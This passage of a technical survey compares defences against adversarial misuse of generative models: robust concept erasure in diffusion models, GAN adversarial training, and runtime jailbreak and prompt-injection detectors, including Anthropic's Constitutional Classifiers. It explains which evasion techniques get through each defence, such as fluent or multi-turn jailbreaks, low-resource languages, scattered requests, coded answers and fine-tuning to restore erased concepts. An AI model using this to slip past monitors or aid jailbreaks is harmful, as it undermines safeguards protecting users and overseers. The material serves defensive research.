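Before AdvUnlearn, *Receler* (2023) used adversarial prompts to train small add-on erasers. The later methods differ in what the attack can change, which largely determines how long they take.

RACE shifts the text embedding, much as CAT does for language models. Optimising an attack over all the denoising steps would be too slow to repeat at every training update, but Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, found that a shift computed at a single step is enough to bring an erased concept back in the finished image. Each update therefore picks one random step, searches for the worst small shift $\delta$ there, and trains the model, given $c+\delta$, to output the target that ESD computes from the unshifted concept $c$. Substituting the shifted embedding directly in ESD's loss gave a worse FID, 33.1 compared with 25.2 for RACE. For nudity, RACE cut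 the success rate of the leading attack with full access by 30 percentage points.

RECE needs no fine-tuning. Text embeddings enter the cross-attention layers through matrices, so a formula can directly give the best edit to these matrices. RECE finds embeddings that could still evoke the erased concept, maps them to harmless ones, and repeats the process. An extra term limits the effect on unrelated concepts. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the whole process takes three seconds.

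STEREO searches more thoroughly for prompts that recover an erased concept. Its first stage alternates this search with erasure updates, so the search has to keep finding new prompts. Its second stage uses all the prompts found to erase the concept. In a test described below, removing one style took 30 minutes on a single high-end processor.

AEGIS adjusts the target concept as well as the adversarial prompt during training. Li and colleagues argue that a single word represents a concept poorly, since an attack can use any related meaning. They search for an embedding near the centre of the group of related meanings and steer the model away from it. Adding this target to plain ESD, without adversarial prompts in training, cut the success rate of one attack from 76.1% to 26.1%. When an update would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS removes part of that movement instead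 of using a retain set. To save time, it takes only one search step per training round.

### Results from one test

Most of these papers use different judges and prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often Van Gogh's style reappeared, in percent. The second column gives the result for the most successful of five attacks that search for prompts, the third for an attack that optimises an embedding, and the fourth for a probe that uses no text. The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts, and higher is better.

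| Method | Ordinary prompts | Best prompt attack | Embedding attack | No text | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Adversarial training clearly works against prompt attacks. AdvUnlearn's 2% attack success rate appears to be one success in 50, and its images are nearly as good as the original model's. But it was trained against prompts, and an attacker who could set the embedding directly succeeded 44% of the time. STEREO removed most of this weakness, with some loss of image quality. *SuMa* (2025) reports the same two findings about STEREO, and adds that RACE is also vulnerable to the embedding attack. RECE is fast, but it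 did worse than plain ESD on ordinary prompts and in all three attack columns.

The test does not include AEGIS, whose results come from Li and colleagues themselves. In their nudity tests, two prompt attacks succeeded 12.1% and 8.5% of the time against AEGIS, 45.8% and 14.1% against STEREO, and 80.1% and 64.8% against AdvUnlearn. AEGIS also had the best FID of the three, at 17.4.

AdvUnlearn's rates are high partly because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoiser, whereas the AdvUnlearn paper recommends the text encoder. The rates also depend on the judge. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.7% for AdvUnlearn on nudity under the second of those attacks, but their stricter judge gave the unprotected model only 39.8%, compared with 100% in the AEGIS paper. AEGIS's lead over STEREO is more believable than its lead over AdvUnlearn.

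FID can also miss damage that users would notice, because it averages over everyday scenes, while erasure does most harm to concepts close to the erased one. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, found that existing methods can preserve general images but fail to preserve images of Will Smith when Barack Obama is erased. They trace this to the erasure step, which doesn't limit how far the concept moves. Their version pushes the concept only a set distance from its old representation, and requires it to keep part of its original similarity to a general category such as "person". They report it as a stand-alone method, but it could also serve as STEREO's second stage.

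### What remains when nobody types a prompt

The "no text" column shows that a model can resist nearly every prompt and still generate the erased concept. The gap was even wider when Xiang and colleagues erased a celebrity's face. STEREO reduced the success rate of all six text attacks to zero, but the text-free probe succeeded 94% of the time.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reached the same conclusion with a different method. It used an audit that Sharma and colleagues designed in 2024, which gives the model a partly noised picture of the erased concept and lets it finish removing the noise with an empty prompt. A classifier then rates its confidence that the result shows the concept, from 0 to 1. Across ten erased objects on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the average confidence was 0.85 for ESD, 0.69 for AdvUnlearn and 0.62 for STEREO.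 The figures for nudity and artistic styles were similar.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the robust methods had hardly erased anything from SDXL. After STEREO, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 72% of images from ordinary prompts, compared with 87% for the original model, and text attacks succeeded 68% to 80% of the time. The audit paper's evidence for a model that blocks text attacks but keeps the concept comes from one object, a golf ball, on an older version of Stable Diffusion. The results for Van Gogh and the celebrity support the claim better.

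The audit also needs a control, because a partly noised picture still contains traces of the concept, and a network might complete the shape from those traces without having learned the concept. Deng and colleagues don't report a score for a model that never saw the concept. Their own method, AVCE, scored 0.18 on the ten objects, so the traces don't always produce a high score, but AVCE trains on signals modelled on the audit. A second audit score is hard to use because they define it as similarity to the concept picture but treat high values as a sign of removal.

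The gap probably exists because robust methods mainly edit the text encoder or the matrices that bring text into the denoiser. Those matrices hold only 2.2% of the denoiser's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3% in SDXL. Cutting the connection between the text and the denoiser leaves the denoiser's ability to generate the images intact.

VisualErase supports this explanation, and it uses no adversarial search. Xiang and colleagues pair each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it, for example a realistic version of a scene in Van Gogh's style. They add noise to the first picture to get $x_t$ and train the model to predict

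$$\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the edited copy. This is exactly the noise whose removal would leave the edited copy, so the model learns to turn one picture into the other as it denoises. It learns this both with the prompt and with an empty one. Training on the prompted half alone left the text-free success rate at 66%, while the unprompted half alone brought it down to 2%. Confining the edit to the matrices that bring text in left it at 46%.

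The same group developed both VisualErase and the text-free probe, so the method's scores of zero need independent checking. VisualErase also needs suitable pairs of images, and when erasing nudity it sometimes produced a blur instead of clothing. However, training it to erase Van Gogh's style took 14 minutes, compared with 30 for STEREO. If others reproduce the result, changing what the denoiser does without a prompt is a better remedy than training against more and more prompts.

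AVCE follows a similar principle. It edits both the cross-attention layers and the self-attention layers, which receive no text. On SDXL, text attacks succeeded against it 15% to 17% of the time for the ten objects. Its FID was 14.9, compared with 11.9 for the original model. RECE produced unusable images in the same test, with an FID of 35.7.

How much this matters to a developer depends on who holds the weights. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, distinguish a hosted service, where an attacker can only submit prompts and look at the images, from a public release, where the attacker controls the whole model. A hosted service needs to resist prompts, and AdvUnlearn or STEREO may be good enough for that. With a public release, the attacker needn't use text at all. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that further training can restore erased concepts, because erasure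 leaves intact much of what the network had learned about them.

Neither of the newer methods has been shown to withstand recovery by fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues say they didn't test fine-tuning or attacks adapted to their method, and the seven attacks on VisualErase don't include fine-tuning. Anyone releasing weights should assume that erasing a concept makes it harder to reach but that a determined user can still recover it. If a concept must be absent from a model, it has to be kept out of the training data, and even then later training could add it.

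### Removing neurons instead

ConceptPrune (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) removes a concept without any training. It switches off the neurons that respond most to the concept in the denoiser's feed-forward layers, which process each part of the image separately. The paper reported that changing a very small share of the weights was enough, and that the removal withstood prompt attacks both with and without access to the model. By these reported results, ConceptPrune is stronger than plain ESD, which changes many more weights and fails under such attacks.

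The weak point of pruning is that one neuron often contributes to several concepts. Xiahou and colleagues found that methods that locate a concept this coarsely can suppress it well but often reduce image quality, because switching off a neuron affects everything else it contributes to. To decide what to suppress, they propose using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity of many neurons into more specific features. Neither the Van Gogh test nor the October audit included ConceptPrune, so its robustness can't be ranked against AdvUnlearn's or STEREO's. Pruning text-independent layers might work better than AdvUnlearn and STEREO did without text, but that is a guess because no one has run the comparison.

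### Making the diffusion process tolerate bad data

Adversarial training has a second, unrelated use in diffusion models, which is to keep denoising reliable when images are noisy or corrupted. *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (2025) argues that this use requires a change to the usual method. A classifier should give the same answer when someone slightly alters an image, but a denoiser's output should change, because it predicts the noise in the image and the alteration has changed that noise.

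The point follows from the noising formula. Adding a small change $\delta$ to a noised image gives

$$x_t+\delta=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\epsilon+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right)$$

so the correct prediction is no longer $\epsilon$ but the whole expression in brackets. A network that ignored the change and answered $\epsilon$ would leave an error of $\delta/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ in its estimate of the clean image. Training on such changes, whether random or chosen by an attack, teaches the network to steer back toward the real data from nearby points.

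The paper reports better results under heavy noise, corrupted training data and attacks on the denoising steps, in tests on artificial data with a known distribution and standard datasets of small images. These tests are a proof of concept and do not include a large text-to-image model. Unlike concept erasure, the method does not restrict what a user can ask for. Its tolerance of scattered corruption also may not extend to poisoning, where an attacker supplies many clean-looking images that all train the model toward the same result.

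### Adversarial training of a GAN's discriminator

In GANs, researchers have applied adversarial training mostly to the discriminator. Rob-GAN, published in 2019, is the best-known example. An attacker makes small changes to real images so that the discriminator takes them for fakes, and the discriminator learns to classify them correctly anyway. In its simplest form, the discriminator's side of the GAN objective becomes

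$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le r}\log D(x+\delta)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The generator still trains as before, with no attack on its own input.

Training the discriminator on adversarial examples can make GAN training more stable because the generator learns entirely from the discriminator's gradients. If tiny changes to an image sharply change the discriminator's output, the gradients are erratic and the generator may learn to adjust details that no person would notice. A discriminator trained to withstand small changes gives steadier gradients. Rob-GAN's inventors reported faster convergence and better images than an established GAN on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training*, from 2020, reported better image scores in less training time, using an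 attack that takes less compute.

The evidence is thin. Most of it comes from a few papers from 2019 and 2020, each comparing its method with GANs of that time, before diffusion models overtook GANs in most text-to-image work. The experiments measure convergence and image quality. Rob-GAN also measures resistance to attack, but only for the discriminator used as a classifier, so these results give no reason to think that the finished generator is any safer.

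A robust discriminator would not stop an attacker from poisoning the generator. The discriminator learns what is real from the training data, so if an attacker adds pictures with a small logo to that data, it rewards the generator for drawing the logo. Training the discriminator to resist small pixel changes doesn't help, because the logo is part of the examples it learns from. The discriminator also can't stop an attacker who tampers with the generator after training, because generating images no longer involves the discriminator. Finding such a backdoor requires examining the generator itself.

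## Choosing a runtime detector for a language model

A runtime detector leaves the model unchanged and checks each request or answer while the model is in use. Operators can add one to a model they can't retrain, and can replace the detector when attackers find a way around it. Detectors differ mainly in the signal they use, which determines what access they need, how much compute they use and which attacks they miss.

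| Signal | What the detector computes | Access needed | Extra work | What usually gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable text | How surprising the tokens are | Any model that outputs token probabilities | One pass or less | Fluent attacks |
| Instability | Whether the result changes when the prompt does | Ordinary queries | Several passes to thousands | Attacks that survive small changes |
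| Meaning | Whether a prompt or response is harmful | The text | One pass through a second model, more if it reasons first | Disguised requests, unfamiliar languages, long conversations |
| Activations | Whether the model's internal state resembles a harmful case | The model's activations | Almost none | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Injected instructions | Whether data contains commands, or an action departs from the task | Retrieved data and planned actions | One check per document or action | Injections that look like part of the task |

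### Improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds too surprising. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that checking perplexity can take very little extra computation, because a model already computes these probabilities when it processes text.

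The perplexity filter works against strings of random-looking tokens. An automated search chooses a suffix's tokens for their effect on the model, so they rarely follow naturally from one another and the perplexity is very high. Fluent text has low perplexity whatever it asks for, because language models are trained to predict it, so a harmful request inside a well-written story passes. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045, so the typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

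A long prompt can also hide a short adversarial suffix from a perplexity filter. If 90 tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each precede 10 tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 37. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests a filter that scores ten tokens at a time.

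Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plain harmful requests. On five small open models, at most 1% of optimised suffixes got past either the ordinary or the windowed version of the filter. But the ordinary version flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions and the windowed one 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block outright, so they suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences. Alon and Kamfonas, who also tested perplexity in 2023, had the same problem with false alarms, according to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024).

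The perplexity filter looked promising at first because the search methods of 2023 struggled to make a suffix both fluent and effective. But *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports adaptive attacks with lower perplexity than natural prompts. In Google's tests on emails containing injected instructions, the filter worked, as expected, extremely well against unreadable strings and poorly against readable ones.

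In *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against nine attacks. The filter let through every prompt from eight of them and 62% of the optimised suffixes from the ninth. The threshold was again the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests, so a single odd request could have set it too high. A lower threshold would have caught more suffixes but raised more false alarms, and it would still have missed fluent attacks.

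### Instability under small changes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that optimised suffixes stop working after a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly alters a fixed share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a simple judge marks each answer as jailbroken or safe. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a safe one. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, but takes $N$ times as many queries.

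Suppose an attack survives in a share $s$ of altered copies, and the copies are independent. With ten copies, it gets through if at least six are jailbroken:

$$P=\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}s^j(1-s)^{10-j}$$

If a hypothetical attack survives in 30% of altered copies, it wins the vote about 5% of the time, but if it survives in 90%, it wins about 99.8% of the time. Voting therefore helps against a brittle attack but is slightly worse against a robust one than using a single altered copy, which would stop the attack 10% of the time.

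In early tests, SmoothLLM worked better against optimised suffixes than against fluent prompts. Without it, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open chat model, and about half the time against Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt and enough swapped characters, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies with 10% of the characters swapped lowered them to 13.9% and 3.1%. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

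Altering characters also makes ordinary questions harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is safe. But a brittle attack works on the unaltered prompt and fails on the altered copies, so the variant, as described, should let it through. They still measured similar robustness, for reasons that are unclear.

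### When SmoothLLM's guarantee holds

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops a suffix attack. The formula assumes that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attack success fell steadily as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero.

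Their weaker version allows the attack to survive with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. If $X$ is the number of altered characters that fall in the suffix, each copy is safe with probability

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,P(X\ge k)$$

In their example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix and the software alters 24 characters, with $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. At least six alterations fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 93%. A vote among ten copies would then stop the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

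That figure depends on how $\varepsilon$ is estimated. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the average success rate over many attacks, but the formula requires an upper bound on the particular suffix's success rate. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives in one altered copy out of twenty, or that one suffix in twenty survives almost every alteration, in which case adding more copies would not stop it. The guarantee also does not cover attackers who adapt to the altered copies, and the experiments tested only two 7-billion-parameter models.

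*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the character changes with ones that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing. The paper reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance in tests with three models and three attacks. Paraphrased copies are readable, but an attack that works through its meaning may still succeed.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

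Erase-and-check also examines many versions of a prompt, but it runs a safety filter on them instead of having the model answer. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to defend against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. To handle suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it checks the full prompt, then removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and checks again after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

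If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens at the end, one of the versions the filter checks is exactly the original request. The method therefore catches every such attack, whatever the suffix contains, as long as the filter recognises the original request as harmful. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92% of harmful requests, and the method passed 97% of safe prompts. A smaller classifier trained for the task reached 100% and 98%.

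This guarantee is firmer than SmoothLLM's because it doesn't depend on how brittle the suffix is, but it covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewrites the request itself, erasing tokens may never produce a version that the filter flags.

The number of checks also grows quickly if the added text can be anywhere. A 100-token prompt requires about 1,800 checks to cover a single inserted block of up to 20 tokens, and more than 160,000 to cover three tokens scattered anywhere. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions without the guarantee. One of them checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detected over 90% of optimised suffixes.

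Wang and colleagues didn't include erase-and-check in their comparison. A 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues groups it with SmoothLLM as a defence that needs multiple runs per prompt, whereas perplexity filters and most guard models need one.

### Guard models and what they miss

A guard model classifies text by its meaning. It can check the prompt before the main model answers, or check the response, usually together with the prompt. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a fine-tuned language model that labels the category of harm. WildGuard also detects whether the main model refused. SelfDefend uses a second language model to identify the harmful part of a request or, in another version, to summarise the request's intent first. GuardReasoner generates its reasoning before the classification. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, is a much smaller classifier, with 86 million parameters, meant to detect both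 jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results, in percent, with Llama-3-8B as the protected model. X-Teaming is an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, and the middle column averages the other eight attacks. The false alarm rates are for OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look toxic. Most of these rates are lower limits, calculated from scores that Wang and colleagues scaled between the best and worst detector.

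| Detector | Optimised suffixes succeed | Eight attacks, average | X-Teaming succeeds | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 15.2 | 91 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 10 | 14.9 | 96 | Fewest |
| SmoothLLM | 2 | 23.5 | 85 | At least 11 |
| Gradient Cuff | 8 | 8.6 | 64 | At least 10 |
| Llama Guard, prompt | 10 | 14.2 | 91 | At least 5 |
| Llama Guard, response | 9 | 13.3 | 96 | At least 1 |
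| Prompt Guard | 0 | 7.0 | 91 | At least 2 |
| SelfDefend, harmful part | 3 | 5.9 | 97 | 22 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 3 | 5.1 | 94 | At least 9 |
| WildGuard, prompt | 2 | 4.1 | 96 | At least 12 |
| WildGuard, response | 5 | 5.9 | 95 | At least 2 |
| GuardReasoner, prompt | 0 | 3.7 | 92 | At least 10 |
| GuardReasoner, response | 4 | 4.0 | 95 | At least 2 |

SmoothLLM still stops most optimised suffixes, but its average attack success rate is higher than with no detector. Nearly all of the increase comes from one multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%, perhaps partly because of how the test handled conversations. Without that attack and X-Teaming, SmoothLLM's average is about the same as the unprotected model's, which still supports the conclusion that it does little against most jailbreaks.

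The best guard models cut the average success rate of the eight attacks by roughly three-quarters. Differences of a point or two among these guards mean little, since most of the attacks covered only 100 requests. Checking the model's response reduced a guard's false alarms, from at least 12% to less than 5% for WildGuard, with only a small loss of protection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context, because a suspicious-sounding question often has a harmless answer.

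The drawback of a response guard is delay, because it has to wait for the whole answer, while a prompt guard can stop a bad request before the model runs. GuardReasoner's prompt version, however, was among the slowest detectors tested. Most of the others added no more than half a second.

OR-Bench is deliberately difficult, so detectors would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the highest false-alarm rate for any detector was 8.3%, which is still far too high for a deployed service.

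The attacks a guard misses depend on its training. Prompt Guard caught every prompt from one collection of handwritten jailbreaks but let through 94% of the prompts that another language model had refined. It also let through every harmful request in Bengali, and Llama Guard let through 95% of them when it read only the prompt. In the test, Llama-3-8B usually failed to give a harmful answer to the Bengali requests, but a model with better Bengali might give one more often.

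X-Teaming evaded nearly every detector, even guards that read the response along with the prompt. La Malfa and colleagues' proofs about harmful tasks split across a conversation explain part of the difficulty. But the test's judge found X-Teaming's final answers harmful enough to count as successful attacks, so the response guards also seem to have missed harm that was visible in the text.

These guards date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. DARWIN's guard, from 2026, did well in its developers' tests, but those tests measured how many prompts the guard caught, so the results can't be compared with the success rates in the table.

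### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations the main model produces while processing text. The simplest kind calculates

$$p(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token. Training on labelled harmful and harmless examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, while the main model stays fixed. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 activations at each layer, one such check takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with billions to process the token itself.

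A probe may detect a disguised request that a text filter misses, if differently worded requests for the same thing produce similar activations. Its accuracy still depends on its training examples, and an unfamiliar attack may produce activations unlike any it was trained on. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, so the operator has to retrain it after updating the model.

Wang and colleagues list several detectors that read activations but tested none as a separate filter. The closest they tested are two methods that use gradients. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes around a prompt. It held X-Teaming to the lowest success rate, 64%, but was slow and had the highest false-alarm rate on everyday instructions. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts. It lowered the average success rate of the other eight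 attacks only from 15.2% to 13.4%. Neither result is much evidence about probes, which need no gradients at run time. Constitutional Classifiers, covered in the next section, provide better evidence because they include a probe that runs while the model writes.

### Detecting injected instructions

An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, so an injection detector has to look for text in the data that is meant to direct the model. It can classify each web page or email before the model reads it, but only if the software keeps that data separate from the user's request.

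Detection is difficult because ordinary documents such as manuals, recipes and work emails are full of legitimate instructions. Errors also add up when an agent reads many documents. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of documents, an agent that reads 50 of them for one task has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Removing the flagged document may do less harm than stopping the task, but the agent can lose information it needs.

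Wang and colleagues tested guard models built for jailbreaks on 203 injection samples. None of the injections made a guard abandon its safety check, but the guards' ability to catch them was "modest at best", so a good jailbreak guard may not also protect an agent from injections. The samples came from a fixed public collection, and adaptive attacks would probably do better.

If the operator can't retrain the agent, a separate monitor can check whether each planned action follows from the user's request, as RETA trains agents to do. This is hard when the injected action looks like a necessary step, as in many of the attacks that succeeded against SecPO. The monitor may also read the same untrusted text as the agent, so it needs protection too.

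### Filters for image generators

An image service can check the prompt, the finished picture or both. A prompt filter can reject a request before the generator runs, but it checks only the words, so it misses prompts that produce forbidden content without naming it. Attacks on concept erasure search for such prompts. Jain and colleagues note that in 2023 Wen and colleagues used automatically optimised prompts to get past the safeguards of Midjourney, a commercial image service. That result is too old to show how well current filters would do.

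A picture filter checks the finished picture, so the wording of the prompt doesn't matter. It runs only after the generator has finished, and it can miss anything its classifier doesn't count as forbidden. For example, AEGIS and VisualErase tested for nudity with different detectors, and VisualErase's was stricter about what counts as nudity. The results suggest that a service using that detector as its filter could let through many pictures that AEGIS's would block, although the two tests also used different prompts.

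## Running jailbreak classifiers in production

A detector that does well in a test can still be impractical in a service with millions of users, where it has to stop harmful answers while the model is still writing, raise very few false alarms and add little to the cost of each answer. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in such a field. Anyone building a weapon would need many answers, so a trick that works only occasionally is much less useful. Nearly all the evidence about these classifiers comes from Anthropic.

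### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English about which content to allow and which to block. In the chemical-weapons rules that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published, helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining school chemistry or the chemistry of baking is allowed. The rules become training data in several steps:

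1. A model with no training to refuse writes requests that cover every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including some that unfold over several turns.
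5. The classifiers train on all of this, plus a pool of ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

The developers can change what the classifier blocks by editing the rules and generating new data, without collecting and labeling examples by hand. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules to set out harmless uses in detail, regenerated the data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier interrupted biology-related requests about 85% less often.

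### The first system

The January 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the response. As the model generated the response, the second classifier estimated at every token whether the complete response would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the output. In a test on 10,000 attacks, harmful information reached the user before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

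Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results come from different ones. In the prototype's test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for production use.

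The improved version used smaller classifiers and many more rules about harmless content. On a set of synthetic jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Most of that computation went into processing prompts, because the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600.

The 0.38-percentage-point increase is uncertain. It amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant. It also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

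In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that used classifiers to guard against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in production it could have retrained them.

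### Reading the response together with its prompt

Further attacks exposed a weakness in judging the prompt and the response separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt, so that it was recognisable only after the model pieced it together. Attackers could also get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

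Such disguises confuse the model too. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. This difference suggests that a better disguise could impair the model even less, which is a bad sign for defenders.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the response in that context as the model writes it. The existing prompt classifier could already do this without special training. People trying to break the system found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt, but classification took 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read every response.

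### Screening all traffic with a cheap first stage

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $q$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+q\,c_2$$

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about $0.33c_2+0.10c_2=0.43c_2$, where $c_2$ is the compute used by the second stage when it runs. The first stage accounted for 77% of the average, so any large further saving had to come from there.

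The January 2026 production system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reuses activations that Claude has already computed, so the first stage's added compute, $c_1$, is close to zero. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which brings average compute down to about $0.055c_2$, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

The drawback is that the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe misses. If the probe escalated 95% of attacks and the second stage caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 90%. Operators can compensate by setting the probe's threshold low, because an escalated exchange continues as normal if the second stage clears it.

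### Training the probe on unfinished answers

The probe has to score every token, but the training data only have a harmfulness label for each whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made two changes to ordinary probe training.

The first change is smoothing. Let $z_t$ be the probe's raw score at token $t$, with positive values meaning "probably harmful". Training uses the average over the last $M$ tokens,

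$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

with $M=16$. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each. By itself, the spike means a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −1.4, or about 20%. One odd word therefore can't stop an answer, while a genuinely harmful passage keeps the score high for many tokens in a row. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which only needs one stored number.

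The second change is to the loss, which becomes a weighted average over token positions:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as this probability moves away from $y$. The temperature $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

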